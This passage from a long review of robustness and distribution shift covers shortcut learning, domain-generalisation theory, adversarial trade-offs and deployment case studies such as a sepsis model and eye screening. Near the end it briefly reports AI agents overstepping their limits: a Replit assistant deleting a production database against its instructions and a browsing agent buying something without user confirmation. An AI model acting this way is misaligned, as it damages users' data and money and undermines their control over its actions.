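The changes were also very mild. The instructions were reworded, but the words of the review or question stayed the same. A model that had memorised an IMDB review and its label could therefore answer consistently in all 24 configurations. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues think that leaked test data is unlikely to explain their results, because models did not favour any particular configuration. This is a good argument against memorisation of the exact prompt, but not against memorisation of the review.

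They also acknowledge that they didn't test closed models, deliberate attacks, tasks that involve tools, or edits that change the meaning. The last omission is serious for anyone who wants to drop robustness tests, because a model that misses a small edit reversing a review's meaning would look perfectly consistent.

### When more accurate models are less robust

If accuracy depends partly on a shortcut, the line relating robustness to accuracy can slope downwards. The Waterbirds dataset consists of pictures of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. In the training pictures, most water birds are on water. A model that relies on the background will score well on similar pictures but may misclassify a duck in a forest. The more it relies on the background, the larger the gap between its accuracy on typical pictures and its accuracy on unusual ones.

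In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found trade-offs like this on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. For Camelyon17, they retrained the last layer of each of ten trained neural networks for one to ten passes through the training data. Home accuracy varied very little, but in nearly every case the versions with higher home accuracy did worse on images from the new hospital.

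The pattern was clearer with a method that pushes models to rely on different features from one another. Accuracy at the new hospital then rose with home accuracy up to a point, but fell as home accuracy increased further.

Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed this because of the models they chose. Researchers often train every model for the same number of passes and put all the results on one plot. When Teney and colleagues did this with their own results, the downward slopes disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar home accuracy and very different accuracy on the new images.

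They also found downward slopes in other researchers' published results on inference between sentences, where the new test sets were very unlike the training data. Those researchers' results on question answering, where the shifts were milder, sloped upwards. Shortcuts may not be the only cause of a negative correlation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, report that noisy data can also produce one when the data contain many features irrelevant to the task.

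Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how often this trade-off occurs in practice. Many of the models that showed it most clearly came from a method designed to produce variety, and few developers would build such models. The trade-off also isn't inevitable, because other researchers have beaten both of the study's best scores on Camelyon17 by using extra knowledge about the task.

The finding still matters when developers choose which version of a model to keep. They usually save several during training and keep the one with the highest home accuracy. If robustness falls as home accuracy rises across those versions, they will discard the more robust ones without testing their robustness.

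### Benchmarks that can't reveal a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that an upward line shows the benchmark is unsuitable for testing reliance on shortcuts, not that shortcuts do little harm.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains the argument with a medical example. Researchers trained a model to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays, but many of the patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment. The model learned to look for the tube. Suppose another hospital also takes many of its X-rays after treatment. Models that rely on the tube will do well at both hospitals, and if each model's accuracy at one is plotted against its accuracy at the other, the points will fall close to an upward line. The plot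 would not show that these models could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who hasn't been treated yet.

According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, new data can expose the shortcut only if the link between the shortcut and the answer is reversed or much weaker there. For example, some film reviews end with a mark such as "8/10", and a classifier could learn to read the mark and ignore the rest. It would do well on any website with the same scale, but the shortcut would be useless on a site without marks and misleading on one where 1 is the best mark.

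Salaudeen and colleagues found that on most leading benchmarks for generalisation, models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on shifted data. They recommend that researchers testing for shortcuts prefer benchmarks without this correlation.

Their argument doesn't refute Miller and colleagues, because the two groups ask different questions. A hospital that wants to use a model on X-rays much like the second hospital's can rely on the line, whether or not the models use shortcuts, but it can't conclude from the line that the models would also work well at a hospital where patients have their X-rays before treatment. If researchers picked only benchmarks without a line, their results would overstate how often accuracy is misleading.

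A follow-up by a partly different team looked for hidden failures inside existing benchmarks. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new items each model got right. A program then searched for a subset of items on which models with higher home accuracy did worse. To guard against chance patterns, the team checked each subset on models it had not used in the search.

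On chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on the home data. On a subset with 77% of these X-rays, the correlation was −0.60, so the other 23% must account for the positive correlation overall. In a dataset of online comments that models classify as toxic or not, the correlation was negative on a subset with about half of the comments. In a set of sketches, the subset with a negative correlation had only 6% of the images. Subsets chosen at random kept the strong positive correlation.

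These results show that an average can hide a large group of cases on which models with higher overall accuracy do worse. They don't show how much worse, because a correlation of −0.60 could accompany a loss of ten points or a tenth of a point. It is also hard to say which patients are affected. One category of problems with the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all X-rays, too small a difference for a doctor to know which patients to worry about.

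The pattern may not extend to more general models. The team also tested models that had learned from images and text together, without training them on the task. For these models, the correlation on the selected images was positive, between 0.62 and 1.00 depending on the dataset. The researchers warn against treating this as proof of robustness, because both sets of images may differ from the models' training data, or the models may already have seen both.

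### Do different robustness measures agree?

The Stanford team whose work CSET describes found little sign that one robustness test could replace the others. Adding edited copies of the training images made models more accurate on slightly different images, but it didn't clearly improve their confidence estimates or their ability to flag unfamiliar images. Methods for improving confidence estimates generally didn't improve the other measures.

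Improving a model's score on one measure didn't usually lower its scores on the others, so developers may be able to combine several methods. But CSET also points out that unmeasured properties, including performance in real use, may not improve when the measured scores do.

Taori and colleagues found a similar problem with artificial changes to images, such as added noise or blur. Models' robustness to these changes was at best a weak predictor of their robustness to natural shifts. A film-review classifier might likewise handle typos well and still struggle with reviews from another website, although we can't judge how likely this is from an experiment on images.

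These results are compatible with the neat lines found by Miller and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Miller and colleagues plotted very weak and very strong models together, so differences in general skill explained most of the variation. The Stanford team examined how each change in training affected a model, and a change can affect one measure while leaving general skill much the same.

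Pre-training helped more broadly in the Stanford study, and it worked best with images paired with text. It also slightly lowered in-distribution accuracy, so a developer who compared the models only on that measure would have chosen the less reliable ones.

### Choosing between models of similar accuracy

Buyers usually compare a few good models whose scores are close together. A correlation across a wide range of accuracies is much less useful for that than for choosing between a model with 45% accuracy and one with 97%, which buyers rarely have to do.

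The emergence study's figures imply that a typical point lies about 6 percentage points above or below the line. The line is therefore accurate enough to predict that models will be more consistent on film reviews than on graduate-level science. On BoolQ, however, the nine models' accuracies ranged only from 88% to 94%, and over that range the line predicts a difference in consistency of about 6 points, no more than the usual scatter. If accuracy varied only as much as it did on BoolQ and the scatter stayed the same, accuracy would explain about 16% of the variance in consistency instead of 92%.

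For some shifts, such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, models fall so close to the line that accuracy can replace a separate robustness test, even for comparing models with similar accuracy. But researchers know this only because they ran both tests on hundreds of models. A new kind of model can also fall far from the line, as pre-trained models did on the wildlife photographs, so developers still need to check that their own model is close to it.

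## What theory says about accuracy under changed conditions

In some of the experiments, the most accurate models were not the most robust. A simple calculation shows that this can happen even with perfect training and unlimited data, so improving training methods and collecting more data may not eliminate the problem.

### A shortcut that beats the genuine cue

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative using only two cues, the wording of the verdict and the film's genre. The wording indicates the right label 85% of the time on any website. On the website that supplied the training data, nearly all the negative reviews happen to be of horror films and nearly all the positive ones of other films, so the genre indicates the right label 95% of the time. On a second website, reviewers like horror as much as other genres, so the genre indicates the right label only 50% of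 the time. On both sites, half the reviews are positive and the two cues' errors are independent.

| Wording | Genre | Share of reviews, training website | Share of reviews, second website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.85 × 0.95 = 80.75% | 0.85 × 0.5 = 42.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.85 × 0.05 = 4.25% | 0.85 × 0.5 = 42.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.15 × 0.95 = 14.25% | 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75% | 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5% |

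When the cues agree, the classifier should give the label they both indicate. They disagree on 18.5% of the training reviews, and the genre is right in 77% of those cases (14.25 ÷ 18.5). The most accurate classifier for the training website therefore always gives the label that the genre indicates. It scores 95% on that website and 50% on the second. A classifier that uses only the wording scores 85% on both.

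More reviews from the training website wouldn't help, because they would only show again that genre is the better predictor there. The brittle classifier would score 10 points higher on a test set from that website.

The result depends on the genuine evidence being weak. Suppose a second genuine cue, such as whether the writer would watch the film again, is also right 85% of the time and is independent of the others. When both genuine cues contradict the genre, the odds favour them by about 32 to 19, since (0.85 ÷ 0.15)² is about 32 and 0.95 ÷ 0.05 is 19. The best classifier therefore now follows them. Its accuracy rises only from 95% to 96.5% on the training website, but from 50% to 85% on the second website. This may partly explain why more accurate models are so often more robust.

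In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky and colleagues created a similar conflict for real neural networks. The task was to identify whether a handwritten digit was below five, but they flipped a quarter of the answers, so the digit's shape predicted the answer only 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits red or green. The colour matched the answer for 80% of one training set, 90% of another and 10% of the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. One given only grey images scored about 73% on both.

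Invariant risk minimization is a training method that looks for cues with the same relation to the answer in every training set. It scored 70.8% on the training data and 66.9% on the test data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that the method can backfire. If shape predicts the answer correctly 90% of the time, and colour does so 80% of the time in one training set and 75% in the other, the ideal solution under the practical version of the method relies on colour even more than a model trained the ordinary way. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the original experiment used test results to choose the method's settings, which a developer facing an unknown shift can't do.

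*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the genuine cue is a combination of two inputs, which is harder to learn than the shortcut. It proves that a training set large enough for a model to learn this combination when there is no shortcut can be too small when there is one.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports an exception. The task was to classify the sum of a list of integers as odd or even, and the shortcut was to check only the largest number. When the share of training examples on which the shortcut worked rose from 50% to 90%, networks with enough capacity became more likely to learn the real rule. The proposed explanation is that a network soon gets the easy examples right, and then learns mainly from those where the shortcut fails. This wouldn't help the film-review classifier, because switching from the genre to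 the wording would reduce its accuracy on the training website. In the integer task, learning to use the sum improves accuracy because the sum always gives the right answer.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier with two possible labels can do on data from a new source. Leaving aside sampling error, it is:

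error on new data ≤ error on home data + ½*d* + λ

The home error is the share of home items that the classifier gets wrong. The other two terms need more explanation:

- ½*d* measures how different the two sources look to classifiers of the kind in use. Any two such classifiers disagree on some share of the home data and some share of the new data. ½*d* is the largest difference between those shares for any pair.
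- λ is the lowest total error, on home data plus new data, that any single classifier of that kind can achieve. It is large if no classifier does well on both.

Suppose the home error is 5%, no pair's rate of disagreement changes by more than 4 points, and some classifier gets 1% of the home data and 2% of the new data wrong. The error on new data is then at most 5 + 4 + (1 + 2) = 12%, which is a useful guarantee. If ½*d* were 30% and λ were 20%, the limit would be 55%, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing.

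For the two film-review classifiers, the limit is even weaker. The wording rule and the genre rule give different labels to 18.5% of the reviews on the training website and 50% of those on the second, so ½*d* is the difference, 31.5%. The best single rule for both sites is to follow the wording, which has an error rate of 15% on each, so λ is 15% + 15% = 30%.

| Classifier | Home error | ½*d* | λ | Limit on new error | Actual new error |
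|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the genre | 5% | 31.5% | 30% | 66.5% | 50% |
| Follows the wording | 15% | 31.5% | 30% | 76.5% | 15% |

The limit is correct in both cases, but it is lower for the worse classifier. This happens whenever the classifier that is more accurate at home is the less robust one. The terms ½*d* and λ are the same for all classifiers of a given kind, so ranking them by the limit is the same as ranking them by home accuracy.

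Developers can estimate *d* without labels by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. Estimating λ is harder because it requires labelled data from the new source, as does measuring the target drop.

Estimating *d* from a sample also adds a fourth term to the limit:

4 × √[(2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/*δ*)) / *m*]

Here *m* is the number of unlabelled items from each source, *v* measures how flexible the classifiers are, and *δ* is the chance that the limit fails to hold. Ben-David and colleagues worked with Amazon reviews and simple classifiers based on 1,600 words and phrases, for which *v* is 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each source and *δ* at 5%, this term alone is nearly 10, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take roughly 400 million reviews from each source. For a large neural network, *v* would be far higher.

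The theory was still useful for comparing sources of training data. Classifiers made more mistakes on clothing reviews when they were trained on product categories with a larger estimated distance from clothing, as expected from the theory.

### When the test doesn't determine which system was learned

In the two-cue example, the genre is clearly the more accurate cue in the training data, but sometimes two cues are equally accurate. If the wording were also right 95% of the time, and the two cues always agreed on the training website, a classifier could follow either one and score 95% on any test from that site. On the second website, it would still score 95% if it had learned to follow the wording, but only 50% if it had learned to follow the genre.

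In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* when it could produce many systems with about the same test accuracy. These systems may behave differently on other data, and which one a developer gets can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

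They distinguish this from cases in which a shortcut improves test accuracy. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, so the most accurate classifier would have to use the marks. Retraining the classifier with different random seeds wouldn't stop it from relying on them.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" illustrates underspecification with a simple model of an epidemic. Early case counts reveal only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Rates of 0.5 and 0.3 per day fit the early data as well as rates of 0.25 and 0.05, because both pairs differ by 0.2. But in the standard model, the first pair implies that about 9% of the population is infected at the peak, and the second about 48%.

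To see how much this matters for neural networks, the team trained 50 copies of the image model ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of how well it would do on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, which has photographs of objects in varied settings and positions, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. The choice of copy therefore mattered for some shifts, but far less than the shift itself, since pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points.

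Language models varied too. The team trained BERT five times from scratch and tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The team then checked whether the models rated a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others with similar scores.

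Underspecification can help developers. In the original two-cue example, choosing a robust classifier lowers accuracy on the training website by 10 points. But if training is underspecified, a developer can test several equally accurate copies under changed conditions and keep the most robust one without losing ordinary accuracy.

### Does robustness to attack cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some kinds of data, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust to small worst-case changes. The data in the proof have one strong feature and many weak ones. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the strong feature matches it with probability *p*, say 95%. Each weak feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean *η* times the label, where *η* is small.

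With 10,000 weak features and *η* = 0.03, each weak feature points to the right label only about 51% of the time, but their average does so more than 99% of the time. Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 2*η*, here 0.06. This is too small to flip the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. But it can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and from −0.03 to 0.03 when the label is −1. The average then points to the wrong label more than 99% of the time.

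Under the theorem, a classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − *δ* has an accuracy of at most *δp*/(1 − *p*) when attacked. If *p* is 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

The 19% figure follows from the classifier's 99% accuracy, which means it gets 1% of inputs wrong. Even if all of these are among the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong, the classifier gets 80% of that group right, by relying on the weak features over the strong one. The adversary can make inputs whose strong feature is right look just like that group. The classifier will then rely on the weak features again and be wrong 80% of the time. It gets at most 20% of the other 95% of inputs right, which is 19%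 of all inputs.

The theorem assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the adversary can reverse all the weak ones. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image datasets are different. They measured the smallest distance between any two training images with different labels in four such datasets, defining distance as the largest difference at any single point, on a scale from 0 to 1.

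| Dataset | Largest change usually allowed in attacks | Smallest distance between different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

They left out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from the last two datasets. If images with different labels are always more than twice as far apart as the largest change allowed, an altered image is still closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the closest class would then be right on every image, altered or not. This does not contradict the theorem, because in the data Tsipras and colleagues used, inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together.

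The reply shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train one. Picking the closest class requires knowing every image that belongs to each class, and the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The method that did best under attack scored 84.5% and 48.6%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised these scores to 84.7% and 52.3%, but accuracy on unaltered images was still 9 points lower than with ordinary training.

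Neither result applies directly to film reviews. The contrast sets show that reviews with different labels can differ by only a word or two, and a simple measure of distance can't separate edits that reverse the meaning from those that preserve it.

### What no finite set of tests can guarantee

For any finite test set, there could be a classifier that gets every test item right and everything else wrong. Its test results would be the same as a perfect classifier's. Training is very unlikely to produce anything so extreme, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the system or the data it will be used on.

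Researchers define robustness relative to particular shifts. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) calls the set of possible test distributions the *robustness set*, and the aim is for a model to do well even on the distribution where its accuracy is lowest. For a film-review classifier, the set might contain reviews from three named websites with typos in up to a tenth of the words. If evaluators can also estimate how common each shift will be, they can calculate expected accuracy instead of worst-case accuracy.

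Estimating accuracy on a new source requires assumptions, even when unlabelled data from that source are available. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly for every kind of shift, even with complete knowledge of the original data and the new inputs. This is because the relation between inputs and labels may have changed in ways that can't be determined from the inputs alone.

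For example, suppose a classifier labels every positive review correctly but mistakes a fifth of the negative ones for positive because they are sarcastic. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, it is 90% accurate, and one in six of the reviews it calls positive is really sarcastic. On a new website, it calls 84% of the reviews positive. There are at least two possible explanations:

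- People there like more films. If 80% of the reviews are positive and a fifth of the negative ones are still sarcastic, the classifier is 96% accurate.
- Sarcasm has become more common along with praise. If one in six of the reviews it calls positive is still sarcastic, it is 86% accurate.

If sarcastic and sincere reviews look alike, the unlabelled texts are the same in both cases.

Garg and colleagues developed a method that often predicts a system's accuracy well under new conditions. It finds a confidence threshold such that the share of items from the original conditions above it equals the system's accuracy on those items. The predicted accuracy under new conditions is the share of new items above the same threshold. On a range of mostly image datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, though the team acknowledges that it must fail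 for some changes in conditions.

Confidence would be a poor guide to accuracy in the two-cue example. The most accurate classifier on the training website is 99% confident when the cues agree and 77% confident when they don't. On the second website, its average confidence falls only to 88%, while its accuracy falls to 50%. Language models can have the same problem because, according to *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), misleading associations in their training text cause confident errors that persist in larger models.

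Testing under more conditions doesn't solve the problem by itself. Kamath and colleagues prove that a cue can have the same relation to the answer throughout an infinite range of conditions and lose it outside that range. They also prove that two conditions are almost always enough to find the stable cues if the data change so regularly that their behaviour over any short range determines their behaviour everywhere. Tests can't establish that data vary this regularly between websites or hospitals.

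*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) recommends relying on features that cause the outcome, because these should stay predictive when conditions change. But someone has to identify those features, which is difficult when the input is an image or text.

A longer test of the same kind mainly reduces sampling error. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), predicting how a system will behave in use also requires that the test inputs represent those it will receive and that the system's success extend beyond the items tested.

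Accuracy under changed conditions is especially hard to predict when failures have rare triggers. Suppose a system fails only on a type of input that makes up one in 10,000 test items. A test with 1,000 items has about a 90% chance of including none of them. If that type makes up one in 20 inputs in real use, the system will fail regularly even if the test found no failures. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves that evaluators who see only a system's inputs and outputs can't reliably estimate the risk when their tests rarely include the trigger. Srivastava discusses additional safeguards, including examining the system's internal workings and monitoring it in use.

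## Observations of AI systems in use

Once an AI system is in use, the conditions it runs under change in ways nobody planned, often several at a time. Studies of systems in use can therefore uncover problems that no test designer thought of. But researchers often can't tell which change caused a failure, because they don't control what changes as they do when they add typos to a test or switch to another dataset.

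### Changes in what users ask

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how people's requests to chatbots vary, using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They took the opening prompt and reply from about 479,000 English conversations and sorted them by date, place and type of user (how early someone started using the service and how many prompts they sent a day).

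From these they made 192 pairings of training and test data, such as training on prompts from Tokyo and testing on prompts from California. They tuned three small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 tuned models. In each pairing, they compared the tuned model with a copy of the same base model tuned on prompts from the test group. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. As with the target drop, harder test prompts can't explain the losses.

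The table shows how often the model with mismatched training lost and won. Most of the other comparisons were ties. Similarity is scored from 0 to 1, and random samples of WildChat prompts score 0.96.

| Test prompts from | Pairings | Similarity to training prompts | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Another type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Another place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

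The three loss rates average 73%, which the paper's abstract describes as a large drop in performance. A loss rate measures how often a model loses a comparison, not by how much, so this average doesn't mean that the models became 73% less accurate. A model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison, and one exactly as good as the model it was compared with would still lose some.

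The age of the training data had a modest effect. The model with older data lost about 54% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, though the losses tended to grow as the data got older.

The effects are much larger for users and places, and harder to explain. Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair of groups in both directions, so the cause can't be that one group had better training data. Prompts from different types of user were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate between user types was twice as high. This is probably partly because both models in the time comparisons had trained on early prompts, so they had more in common.

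Repeated prompts may also have contributed. In a small sample, Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent the same template with minor changes, so a model tuned on a group's prompts may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. Doing worse on those templates would still matter to the people who use them, but it would be weaker evidence of how well models cope with new users in general.

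The prompts came from real use, but the 81 models never served the users who wrote them. These models were also small, and developers tune large general models on much more varied data, so losses in large general models may be much smaller.

### Sepsis warnings in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

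Epic reported an AUC of 76% to 83% for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a patient without it, so random scores would give 50%. In 2021, researchers in Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 63%. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The patient had sepsis in only 12% of the stays with an alert.

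The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the discrepancy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis, when a warning is of little use. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one health authorities use and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

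The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that measured how much the model's performance depends on the timing of its predictions. The AUC was 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model and the hospital were the same each time, so this is a rare field study that comes close to isolating a cause.

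Any model would probably do somewhat worse on earlier predictions, because patients show fewer symptoms then. But a score of 53% is barely better than chance, which suggests that the model relied heavily on signs of the doctors' suspicions. The X-ray model that relied on chest tubes had a similar problem. Adding typos to the medical notes would not have revealed this reliance.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version's AUC was 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the original. The new version's AUC fell by only 1 to 3 points when they excluded predictions made after clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

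The new version still raises many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out 30% of the sepsis cases at the Michigan site.

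In field studies, unlike in benchmarks, a system can also affect the answers it is scored against. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals switched versions, so any change in this effect was probably small. The study didn't measure whether the new model saved lives.

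As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the revised model, and more than 100 were still using the original.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million diabetes patients, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to assess a photograph of their eye. A Google model could detect the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and give a result within ten minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses used the model in 11 clinics.

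The developers had trained the model on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject poor ones. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the model rejected more than a fifth of the images, because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also delayed results. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

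Rejecting a blurred image is safer than guessing, and would score well on a test of whether a model can detect cases it is likely to get wrong. But accuracy on the images a model accepts is a poor measure of how many patients it helps. If a system rejects 21 of 100 images and gives correct results for 90% of the rest, it gives a correct result for only about 71 of the 100.

The clinics differed from the laboratory in several ways, including the lighting, the workload, the internet connection and the consequences of a rejected image. The observations show that these differences caused problems, but not how much each one contributed. A robustness test with darkened images might have predicted the rejections but would not have predicted the slow uploads or the extra journeys.

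*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's medical records. A rejected image no longer automatically meant that the patient had to travel. This made the service more resilient without changing the model.

In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the system was 94.7% accurate and retina specialists were 93.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The system found 91.4% of the cases that needed attention, while the specialists found 84.8%. Most of the earlier trouble therefore probably came from conditions in the clinics rather than from how well the model read a clear photograph. Google says the model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

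### Medical advice for the public

In the medical cases above, the inputs came from hospital records or a camera, but a chatbot depends on what its user chooses to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much this matters in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

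Each participant read a medical scenario, named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

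| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models chose the best action about as often as the control group, but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost during the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user left important details out of the first message, and in only seven of those did the user add more symptoms later.

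Users also picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Listing fewer conditions also lowered their scores, because one relevant condition was enough to count as a success.

This is mostly a mismatch between the test and the use rather than a lack of robustness to wording. A rewording test keeps the information in the question the same. If a user doesn't mention a stiff neck, a model that handles every rewording may still miss the diagnosis. A better model might ask about the neck, but an exam that supplies all the symptoms can't test whether a model would ask.

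Wording mattered in some conversations. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One response advised lying down in a dark room, while the other correctly advised emergency care. A consistency test could reveal this kind of failure.

The participants were acting out scenarios, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more carefully or less so. The models are also old now, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a high score on medical exams wouldn't be enough to show that they do.

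### Incidents without a count of successes

AI agents have also failed in public. Rabanser and colleagues cite three incidents:

- In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database (one that a live service depends on), although its instructions forbade this.
- OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.
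- A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

Such incidents show that a failure is possible and how much harm it can do. After the Replit case, a company has good reason to keep backups and deny an agent permission to delete data, instead of relying on written instructions. Rabanser and colleagues also use the incidents as evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and real results. The incidents are weaker evidence for that claim, because even an agent that is 99.99% reliable will fail about 100 times in a million tasks.

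To calculate a failure rate, we need to know how many tasks the agents attempted. One deleted database in 1,000 tasks would be alarming, while one in ten million might compare well with human programmers. The number of failures is uncertain too, because dramatic incidents make the news while small errors often go unreported.

Self-driving cars show how much the count of successes matters. California requires companies to report *disengagements*, which occur when a car on a public road leaves autonomous mode, and there are also records of the miles driven. Pan and colleagues analysed the figures for four companies from December 2017 to November 2019.

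| Company | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

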